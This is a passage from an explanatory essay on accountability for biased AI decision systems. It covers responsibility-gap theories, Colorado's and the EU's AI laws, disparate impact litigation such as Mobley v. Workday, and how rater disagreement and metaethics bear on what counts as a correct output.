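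Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time. It will misjudge about 60 of every 1,000 patients, yet its engineers can say that it is performing as promised, even though somebody decided that a 6% error rate was good enough. Their defence sounds stronger if the developers have also equalised the error rate for lighter and darker skin. But a patient whose cancer the system missed still has no explanation, and the company can respond to her objections by switching between citing the system's average accuracy and calling her case a bug.

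People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, when the bullet helps cause the death but has no intent. Cooper and colleagues think that fairness research has weakened this barrier to accountability too, by tracing discrimination to biased data rather than to the nature of machine learning. This is only partly convincing, because people can blame the data instead, as Zajko observed. They can also blame mathematics. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, which answered criticism of COMPAS by blaming the conflict between fairness measures.

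Ownership without liability means claiming strong property rights over software while disclaiming responsibility for it in the terms customers accept. Correcting a model's bias doesn't change this, because the vendor can treat the correction as a trade secret and refuse to let independent auditors check it. Katyal writes that US courts too often deny defendants access to the source code of software that produced the evidence against them.

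Cooper and colleagues propose wider use of strict liability, under which a company must compensate people its product harms, even if nobody proves the company was at fault. They would impose it on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. An applicant would then depend less on proving which company had been careless. But she would be compensated without getting an explanation of the decision.

### Whether anyone is responsible

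Nissenbaum's barriers hide people who are to blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), makes the more radical claim that sometimes nobody is to blame. He argues that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control. With an ordinary product, the operating instructions pass control from the maker to the user. If someone burns down a house with a candle that worked normally, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

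A machine that keeps learning after its sale does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

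This argument is weaker for a bias that somebody has already identified. Once a test has shown that a model favours one group, its maker can foresee that it will keep doing so, even without knowing which applicants it will harm. Hiring vendors also decide when to retrain their models and release updates, so they have more control than the maker of a lift that retrains itself. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. His responsibility gap is most plausible for harms that nobody could reasonably have looked for.

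*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think the responsibility gap is impossible to close, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates such a gap. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage" that comes from treating software as partly responsible. It argues that software that merely optimises cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with people: designers answer for the design, deployers for the setting and its pressures, and operators for checking the results. But Matthias would agree that the machine is not responsible. He argues that the people lacked control over it, and dividing up their duties does not show that they had control.

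John Danaher, by contrast, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. His argument is somewhat appealing when every option is terrible. If a hospital has one ventilator and two dying patients, for example, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a doctor from blame. The argument is much less appealing in hiring, where an employer can usually look at the application again.

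The difficulty may even be that too many people are responsible, as Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the accident had nothing to do with him, and the parents can ask him what happened and whether he took care. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

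Contributing to harm is enough to make someone answerable for it, even if their contribution could not have caused it alone. In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car speeds up during a brief gap in the fog, its owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but the engineer and the owner are each answerable for all of it, and would remain so if more people had contributed.

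On this view, the developer, the vendor and the employer could all owe the rejected applicant an answer. Kiener admits that holding everyone answerable is impractical, especially when hundreds of people worked on a system, but that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

One solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that military commanders should accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. But blame usually implies fault, and agreeing to be blamed doesn't put an innocent commander at fault. Accepting a duty to answer avoids this problem, because a person can promise to explain and apologise without having done wrong. Kiener thinks that when someone who was involved takes on this duty, they also permit others to single them out, so singling them out is no longer unjust.

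Kiener's argument gives good reason to think that somebody owes the applicant an answer, but that answer may not be useful. He accepts that it may be as short as "I did my best, but I failed". If five companies each told her this, she would still not know why the system rejected her. Lechterman's accountability gap would remain, because the people who owe her an account cannot give one.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

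Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person, someone who had little control over what the system did. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage, and describes how this can happen. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains in its introduction to Elish's work. Cooper and colleagues see this as a new version of Nissenbaum's scapegoat. They cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, where blaming the driver for misuse can draw attention away from unclear or misleading information about what the system can do.

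Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and screening software passes 50 of them to a recruiter. The employer says a human makes every hiring decision. The recruiter can turn down any of the 50, but she can't choose a good applicant from the 950 she never sees. Reviewing those 950 for three minutes each would take her more than 47 hours. If the shortlist is biased, she may have to defend a result she had almost no power to change.

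Some reviewers have real control. The officers who arrested Choudhury could have decided that the two pictures showed different men. They therefore bear some responsibility for the arrest, as do the people who gave them matches from an algorithm with a known bias.

Correcting a system for bias can make things worse for the recruiter who reviews its output. After announcing that its software is now fair, an employer may assume that the recruiter caused any remaining disparity. To have real control, she would need to see a sample of the rejected applications, have time to read them, and be able to overrule the software without penalty. Sharma and Molamohammadi also recommend that employers decide in advance at what level of disparity they will suspend the system.

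### Records and a named owner

Better records might have allowed the parties in the fictional case to answer. Sharma and Molamohammadi want a log of the software version used for each screening decision, the cut-off applied, and any manual changes. They also want vendors to keep a history of their updates.

Suppose the employer in the earlier example raised its cut-off from 50 to 70 the same month the vendor updated the model. An investigator who had the old model and the original applications could test each version of the model with each cut-off, and count how many of the 100 applicants in each group would get an interview in each of the four cases.

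| | Cut-off of 50 | Cut-off of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 from group A, 70 from group B | 30 from group A, 30 from group B |
| New model | 70 from group A, 90 from group B | 30 from group A, 10 from group B |

Group B loses out only when the new model is used with the higher cut-off, so the vendor and the employer both contributed. Without the old model and a log of the settings, the investigator would have only the last result, and each company could keep blaming the other.

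Contracts could settle in advance who repairs which part, how quickly and at whose expense. The employer could also promise to reconsider past applicants when someone discovers a bias. Sharma and Molamohammadi say that nobody has tested their proposals in practice. Amsterdam's openness with journalists is some indirect evidence that records help, since the journalists found problems that the city's own fairness measure had missed. But someone still has to give the explanation that records make possible.

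Theories of group decisions offer one reason to name a single person. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a responsibility gap as a case where no individual is counterfactually responsible, meaning roughly that no one could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. This can happen without AI. If three managers decide by majority and all vote to reject an applicant, none of them could have saved her by changing their own vote. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about groups that judge options, such as job candidates, by several criteria. The group's procedure can avoid both gaps and the fragmentation of responsibility among members only if one person determines the group's decision.

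That result concerns voting rather than supply chains, and letting one person decide everything would often be a bad way to hire. But the person who answers for a decision need not have made every part of it. An employer could appoint a manager whom any rejected applicant can turn to, whichever supplier caused the problem. The manager would need a contractual right to the suppliers' records and the power to suspend the system. Otherwise, they would take the blame for problems they could not investigate or stop.

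### Outside audits

Auditors could check whether these answers are true. Cooper and colleagues want auditors to examine each stage of development so that they can connect a harm to the stage that produced it. The employer in the fictional case had an annual audit, but it tested the components separately and missed the bias. Auditors therefore need to test the whole system as well.

New York City provides the best evidence so far on compulsory audits. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary (the next section covers each party's duties under the law). Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found such reports from only 5% of employers. The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because some employers fall outside its definitions. A separate analysis of 116 audits found widespread missing data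 on applicants' race or sex, opaque methods and unsuitable measures. Some audits measured who advanced but not whether the software had filtered out qualified people from some groups more than others. Vendors could refuse to take part by citing trade secrets.

The Gender Shades audit had a more encouraging result, although how much of the later improvement it caused is uncertain. The researchers did not need the companies' permission because they could submit photographs to the products and publish the results. Outsiders can test employers similarly by sending invented job applications, but they need inside help to find out which supplier's component caused a difference.

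Katyal therefore wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, along with codes of conduct and published statements of a system's likely effects. Insiders know things that trade secrecy hides from everyone else, but they may break a confidentiality agreement by revealing them. Christopher Wylie took that risk when he disclosed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertisements, and federal inquiries followed.

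## What the law asks of those who have corrected a bias

Once an insider or auditor has exposed a bias, the company will usually correct it, and a court or regulator may then have to decide how the correction affects the company's liability. The law can treat the correction as a complete defence, as evidence that the company took reasonable care, or as no defence. Colorado has enacted all three approaches since 2024, in an act that never took effect and in the one that replaced it.

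### Correction as a full defence

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, a company accused of breaking the act had a defence if it had corrected the violation and adopted a recognised framework for managing risk, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

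If an employer that followed such a framework had found that its software was rejecting qualified women and fixed it, the repair could have defeated the attorney general's case without helping the women it had already rejected. Those women could still have sued, because the act left ordinary discrimination law in place. The defence therefore worked only against the attorney general, but it gave companies less reason to avoid looking for bias.

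The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has a weaker version of this defence. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix seems possible and the company did not break the law knowingly or repeatedly. Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. But the new act has no separate duty to prevent bias, so the violation a company fixes will usually be something like a missing notice.

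### Correction as evidence of reasonable care

The 2024 act also required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law would presume they had done so if they met its specific requirements. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, assess each high-risk system every year and tell the attorney general if it discovered discrimination. The attorney general could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a company had completed its assessments but ignored the results. How quickly a company corrected a bias would have been evidence of whether it had taken reasonable care.

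The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, is similarly meant to prevent bias before it hurts anyone. It classes most software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Developers of such systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures to prevent and reduce them. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their outputs. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, the act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider this disproportionate.

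A developer that has reason to think its system breaks these rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. This is a separate duty, and fulfilling it is not a defence to a discrimination claim. The developer does not have to tell the people whom the old version assessed. Those people can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affected them, but they would need to know they had reason to ask.

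The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as toys.

Testing for racial bias usually requires data on people's race, which European data protection law restricts. The original AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Developers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which protects people's privacy but also destroys some of the best evidence of whom the old version harmed.

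### Colorado's second act

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the replacement act in May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. He had worried from the start that the first act would hold back innovation, and industry groups said small companies could not afford to comply with it. A coalition of labour, consumer and civil rights groups had defended it.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
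|---|---|---|
| Preventing bias | Duty of reasonable care, with risk programmes and yearly assessments | No duty beyond existing discrimination law |
| Discovering discrimination | Company must tell the attorney general | No duty to report it |
| Effect of complying | Presumption of reasonable care | No defence to breaking any other law |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal | Explanation, correction of data, human review where "commercially reasonable" |
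| Who enforces the act | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The rewrite's main change was to remove the 2024 act's requirements to prevent discrimination, though it is often described as a move from prevention to explaining decisions. Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe human review as new, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the 2024 act already gave people rights to an explanation, a correction and an appeal.

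An employer that uses software to screen applicants in 2027 must tell them so beforehand, at least through a prominent public notice. If the software rejects an applicant, the employer must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can ask for the software's name, version number and developer, and the kinds of personal data it used. The employer and the developer must both keep records for three years, and the developer's must include version identifiers and logs of changes. The developer must also tell employers about any update likely to have a material effect on the outputs, which would cover most bias corrections. These rules would have helped in Sharma and Molamohammadi's fictional case, where nobody knew whether the takeover had caused the bias. However, they do not require anyone to keep the old model or to tell past applicants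 that it was faulty.

She can also have inaccurate personal data corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If every fact about her is right and the model is biased, she has nothing to correct and has to rely on human review. The act sets a fairly high standard for that review. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to override the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the output. If one in twenty of the 950 rejected applicants in the earlier example asked for a review, the reviews would take less than two and a half hours in total. An employer would find it harder to call that commercially unreasonable than the 47 hours it would take to review all 950.

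California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day and apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A human reviewer can therefore keep a system outside the rules, but only if she can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

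Colorado's attorney general has to adopt rules by 1 January that will determine how much a rejected person learns. Under an August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a company would have to give the principal reasons for its decision, along with any score and any inferences it drew from personal data. Citing its internal standards would not be enough. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant whose landlord charges a double deposit learns that software scored her likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score. The US Chamber of Commerce still considered the revised October draft too demanding, and in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) it asked for at least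 a year to comply after the final rules appear.

Even a full explanation of this kind could leave a bias hidden. The tenant would not learn whether the software gave lower scores to white tenants with the same history, because finding that out requires comparing many people. The 2024 act required companies to look for such patterns but gave people no new right to sue. The 2026 act requires developers to disclose "known limitations", so a developer that never tests for bias has less to disclose. Neither act requires a company that corrects a bias to reopen its earlier decisions.

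The new act also leaves out several systems described in earlier sections. It exempts advertising, so an employer whose job advertisements reached only men would not have to notify women. Hospitals mostly need to give patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies. A patient left out of a care programme because of a cost-based score would therefore have no right under the act to an explanation.

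### Who pays for discrimination

The 2026 act relies on existing state law for discriminatory decisions and divides the fault between developer and deployer. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $50,000 and finds the employer 60% at fault and the software vendor 40%. The employer owes $30,000 and the vendor $20,000, and any contract that makes one cover the other's share is void. This addresses ownership without liability, one of Nissenbaum's barriers, because a vendor can no longer sign away its responsibility. But the act does not make each company liable for the whole sum unless existing law already does, so if the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may not receive its $20,000 share.

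A vendor is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. If an employer uses an interview-scheduling tool to rank candidates instead, the employer alone is liable for the result. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to make documentation critical for both sides.

### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the first act. It argued that the act violated free speech by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). It also argued that the act was vague, burdened commerce between states and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the first time federal authorities had joined a suit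 against a state AI law. The department argued that the act "compels discrimination", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. This argument resembles Domingos's complaint about debiasing, since a company that must avoid unequal results has a reason to take race or sex into account.

The rewrite removed the duty that provoked most of these objections, but the case is still open. A court order of 27 April, *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement act from the same legislative session, and it bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, so it may take effect in January without being enforceable. A company that fails to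 explain a rejection that month might never face a penalty, even if xAI loses. Suits under ordinary discrimination law can go ahead in the meantime.

### Disparate impact

Those suits often rely on disparate impact, because software can disadvantage a group without anybody intending it. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work. A case can have three steps.

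1. The applicant identifies a practice and shows, usually with statistics, that it disadvantages a group that the law protects.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the employer's needs, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

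Suppose software selects 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, below four fifths. The employer proves that people with higher scores do better at the job. The applicant's expert then builds a version that predicts performance equally well but selects 280 men and 240 women, raising the ratio to 86%. If the employer refuses to switch, it should lose the case. This third step may matter more for software than it did for written exams, because developers can often find several models of similar accuracy with quite different effects on each group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did by changing the target variable.

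A correction can help either side in such a case. When a vendor releases a fairer version that works as well, applicants can cite it as an alternative against any employer that keeps the old one. An employer that installs the new version promptly can reply that it never refused an alternative. But the people the old version rejected still have a claim at the second step if that version did not predict who would do the job well.

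Balancing the final results between groups is not a defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, Black state employees passed a written test for promotion at about 68% of the rate for white employees. The state promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Black employees who had failed the test could still challenge it, because the law protects individuals and promoting other Black employees did not help those who had failed.

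Some corrections are themselves unlawful. Title VII forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If courts treat a software score as a test result, an employer could not use the group-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done much better than Black ones. The city lacked the strong evidence it needed that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But the Court allowed employers to consider fairness while designing a test, so correcting a model before anyone relies on its results is legally safer than changing the results afterwards.

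The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, to stop using disparate impact theory. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, but they now must gather statistics and pay experts without the government's help.

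### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading US case on hiring software, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let him invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. She thought they could litigate the main issue together, even if employers gave different weight to Workday's recommendations.

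Workday has since failed to have the central claims dismissed. In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. Under California law, Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. This could matter to someone like Juan, whom ten employers rejected using the same software, because he could sue the one company involved in every rejection. On 6 July Lin also refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That law is easier on defendants than Title VII. They can win by showing that they relied on a reasonable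 factor other than age, and they do not have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs the results of its bias tests on one product, Candidate Skills Match, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday also does not have to hand over its customers' records of applicants, because its contracts say those records belong to the employers, as the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. The plaintiffs may therefore have to collect the evidence for the first step from many companies.

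A vendor can thus test its product through its lawyers, correct any bias they find and keep the findings secret. Secrecy may encourage companies to test, but it keeps rejected applicants from learning what the company found or when. A company usually cannot rely on privileged tests in court while withholding them, so Workday will probably have to disclose these results if it wants to use them to prove its software is fair. No ruling so far has decided whether the software discriminated.

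### New York City's audits

New York City requires employers to publish a summary of their bias audits, the kind of publication that Workday avoided. An independent auditor must carry out the audits each year and calculate selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also tell candidates in the city about the hiring tool at least ten business days before using it. The law doesn't require any particular result, so an employer could publish a selection-rate ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though the published ratio would give lawyers the first step of a disparate impact case. The audits also don't have to cover age or disability, so a tool could have perfect ratios and still have the age and disability biases that Mobley alleges.

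Few employers appear to publish anything, and the city has done little about it. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined how the city enforces the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, which is not surprising, since applicants are unlikely to know about a violation when the employer discloses nothing. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls went to the wrong place.

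### Defective software in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products, including AI systems and other software, that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability for harm from defective products, so a developer can be liable even if it tested conscientiously for bias. A court can presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

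The directive treats corrections fairly sensibly. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. But if a defect comes from a later update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, a manufacturer that still controls the software cannot escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when sold. A manufacturer that knows its system misses skin cancer in darker-skinned patients therefore has a strong reason to correct it quickly, though it may still have to compensate the patients whose cancer the old version missed.

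Those patients can use the directive because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A job applicant rejected because of the same kind of flaw would have to bring her case under discrimination law, where she may first have to find out that the software treated her group differently.

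## What makes an output correct

Bias is a departure from a standard, so anyone who alleges it needs some idea of what a correct output would have been, and that depends on the kind of output. A lawyer can show that a system misses skin cancer in darker-skinned patients by comparing its answers with biopsies. A rejected job applicant has no comparable evidence, because nobody can observe how well she would have done the job, and people may disagree about what doing it well means.

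### Four kinds of output

Some outputs state facts that people can check. Suppose a chatbot tells a benefit claimant that she has a month to appeal. The answer is correct if that is the deadline, and she can check it by looking up the regulations. Bias in such outputs is also fairly easy to establish. If the chatbot gives the right deadline to 98% of people who ask in English but only 80% of those who ask in Polish, people can see that something is wrong without a theory of justice.

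Other outputs predict what a person will do. If a tool gives a defendant a 70% chance of being arrested again, neither an arrest nor a clean record proves the prediction wrong. It is correct if about 70% of the people who get this score are arrested, so showing an error takes many cases. If only five of ten such people are arrested, that could easily be chance, since an accurate score would produce five or fewer arrests about 15% of the time. Fifty out of 100 would be strong evidence that the score is too high, though it would not show how many of those people committed crimes.

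An output can also apply a rule that people have already agreed on, as when software decides whether a comment breaks a forum's ban on obscene language. The correct output is the one a competent person would reach by applying the rule. One seemingly natural approach is to ask people for the facts and let a computer apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with invented rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 images or texts, and two groups of 20 people judged every item. One group answered only factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. The other read the rule and said whether each item broke it.

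The rules depended only on those facts, yet the factual answers implied more violations than the direct judgements did, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. Models trained on the factual answers were also harsher than those trained on the direct judgements. One explanation the researchers offer is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could hurt someone, which is an example of inductive risk. They treat the direct judgements as correct, but admit that whether judges should settle the facts first is an open question. If they are right, a developer could remove all prejudice from the factual labels and still build a system that is stricter than the people whose rule it enforces.

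Finally, an output may answer a contested question of value. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she has a duty to take her ageing father into her home, and it answers that she does not. Evidence could show that the answer relies on a false belief, perhaps about what a care home costs. But two people who agree on all such facts can still disagree about the duty, and philosophers disagree about whether one of them must be mistaken.

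A single output often combines several of these. A "high risk" flag on a welfare claim, for example, contains both a prediction and a judgement about how much risk justifies an investigation.

### How raters make ground truth

Developers often get their ground truth from people, especially for rules and values. To build a detector of offensive comments, for example, a developer writes guidelines that define "offensive" and give examples. Raters, often crowd workers, label each comment, and the developer keeps the majority label. The developer then trains the model on some of these labels and tests it on the rest. As with Delphi, an accuracy of 90% shows only that the model usually agrees with most raters.

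Suppose 60 of 100 people rate a comment as offensive and 40 do not. The majority label is "offensive", the same label the comment would get if 99 people objected. A model that gives this label is scored as fully correct, although it contradicts 40 of the people whose judgement it is meant to reproduce. A platform that relied on such labels to remove offensive comments would remove all of 1,000 comments with this split.

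The label also hides who disagreed. Suppose the comment contains a slur that the people it once insulted now use among themselves. Of the 100 raters, 25 belong to that group, and only five of them call the comment offensive, compared with 55 of the other 75. The total is still 60, so the model learns to delete comments written the way the group talks. Asking only members of the group would help, but *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) points out that people within an identity group also differ over reclaimed language, so a single label for each group would also hide disagreement.

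Few datasets have 100 raters for each item, and many have only a handful. If three raters came at random from the same population, the chance that most of them would call the comment offensive is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The same comment would therefore enter the data as inoffensive about a third of the time. In 28% of cases (0.6³ + 0.4³), all three raters would agree, and the data would contain no sign of disagreement. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that collecting more ratings per item is an efficient way to make evaluations more reliable.

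### Keeping disagreement in the data

Such splits are common. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed about 48.7% of the posts in the training data. In 42.6% of the disputed posts set aside for testing, they differed only over whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive.

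The workers had also marked the words that led to their choice. In 58% of the pairs who split between "hateful" and "offensive", the two people agreed on more than half of the words that either had marked. This suggests that they often noticed the same things but disagreed about where "offensive" becomes "hateful". With only three raters per post, though, some disputes may come from one person misreading the post.

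A model trained on the majority labels matched them for 80% of the posts on which the workers had agreed but only 58% of the disputed ones. Its overall accuracy of 69% does not show this difference. Accuracy on the disputed posts was low partly because replacing one worker could have reversed many of their labels. The problem also affects tests of language models that grade other systems' work. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines three such benchmarks, in which human raters reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of items and low consensus on 3% to 50%.

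Hiring experts doesn't necessarily settle which outputs are correct. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error. Much of the disagreement was consistent, because the experts followed different clinical frameworks and held different views about what an AI system should do for a patient. If one expert rates an answer one out of five and another rates it five, the average is three, which neither of them thinks is right.

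Researchers used to treat disagreement between raters as noise and remove it by taking the majority label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes why they came to doubt this, partly because people who judge whether one sentence follows from another still disagree when researchers collect more ratings. A developer can instead train a model to predict the spread of ratings or each rater's answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between such systems. In one item, someone replies "hi" to a man who has just said "hi!", and four people rated the sarcasm of the reply as 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale of 1 to 6. A system that predicted the spread perfectly would give 50% to 1 and 25% each to 2 and 3.

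For yes-or-no questions, the organisers add up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For the comment in the earlier example, a model that predicts a 60–40 split has a distance of 0 from the raters. A model that predicts 90–10 has a distance of |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|, or 0.6, and one that is certain of the majority label has a distance of 0.8. The usual measure counts all three predictions as correct.

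The three best systems in the competition first predicted each rater's answers, then calculated the spread of answers from those predictions. The winning system improved greatly when given examples of each rater's past answers and hardly at all when given facts such as the rater's age or sex, although another team's model improved when given raters' nationality and ethnicity. Individual answers are still hard to predict. In a task about whether a reply was ironic, the winner mispredicted 28.9% of individual answers, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer.

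Muhumuza and colleagues tried both methods on their disputed posts, and neither brought the model closer to the majority. The version that modelled 106 raters separately matched the majority slightly less often, but its average confidence in its mistakes about hateful and offensive posts was much lower (0.50 instead of 0.71). The lower confidence is useful if the platform sends uncertain cases to a person.

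A platform that knows about the 60–40 split still has to choose a threshold for removal. It would remove this comment at 50% but keep it at 75%. Keeping a record of the disagreement makes it harder for whoever sets the threshold to present the result as a fact about the comment.

### Could everyone be wrong?

Even if all 100 raters had agreed, their answer might still have been wrong. Whether a value judgement can be wrong when everyone agrees on it is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether they can be true.

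Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), some accounts add that these facts are independent of human thought. If they are, everyone could be wrong about them. A chatbot trained in a society where every rater approved of slavery could match its ground truth perfectly and still be mistaken. On this view, an output is morally biased if it departs systematically from the moral truth, and even a perfectly representative sample of opinion may contain the bias.

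Nobody can look up the moral truth. Critics of moral realism take deep and lasting disagreement as a sign that there are no moral facts to find. Realists reply that many moral disputes come from disagreements about non-moral facts, or from people's interests distorting their judgement. A developer can partly test this reply by giving raters the same information and seeing whether they still disagree. Error theorists accept that moral claims purport to report facts but think no such claim is true. If they are right, no moral verdict from a chatbot could be correct, and neither could a complaint that the verdict was morally biased.

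Relativists think that a moral judgement can be true relative to one group's traditions, convictions or practices and false relative to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) uses the claim that polygamy is wrong as its example. The chatbot's answer about the ageing father might also be true relative to one society and false relative to another, so calling it biased is incomplete without naming the group. Most relativists apply the standards of whoever makes the judgement, but others apply those of the person being judged. The difference matters when a company in one country answers a woman in another.

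Delphi's makers moved towards this way of speaking when they described its verdicts as predictions of what US participants would say. But a poll of a group's members may not match the group's standards, because members can misapply their own traditions. Relativism also does not show that a chatbot should tolerate every moral view. Most philosophers reject that inference, and the claim that we ought to be tolerant is itself a moral claim.

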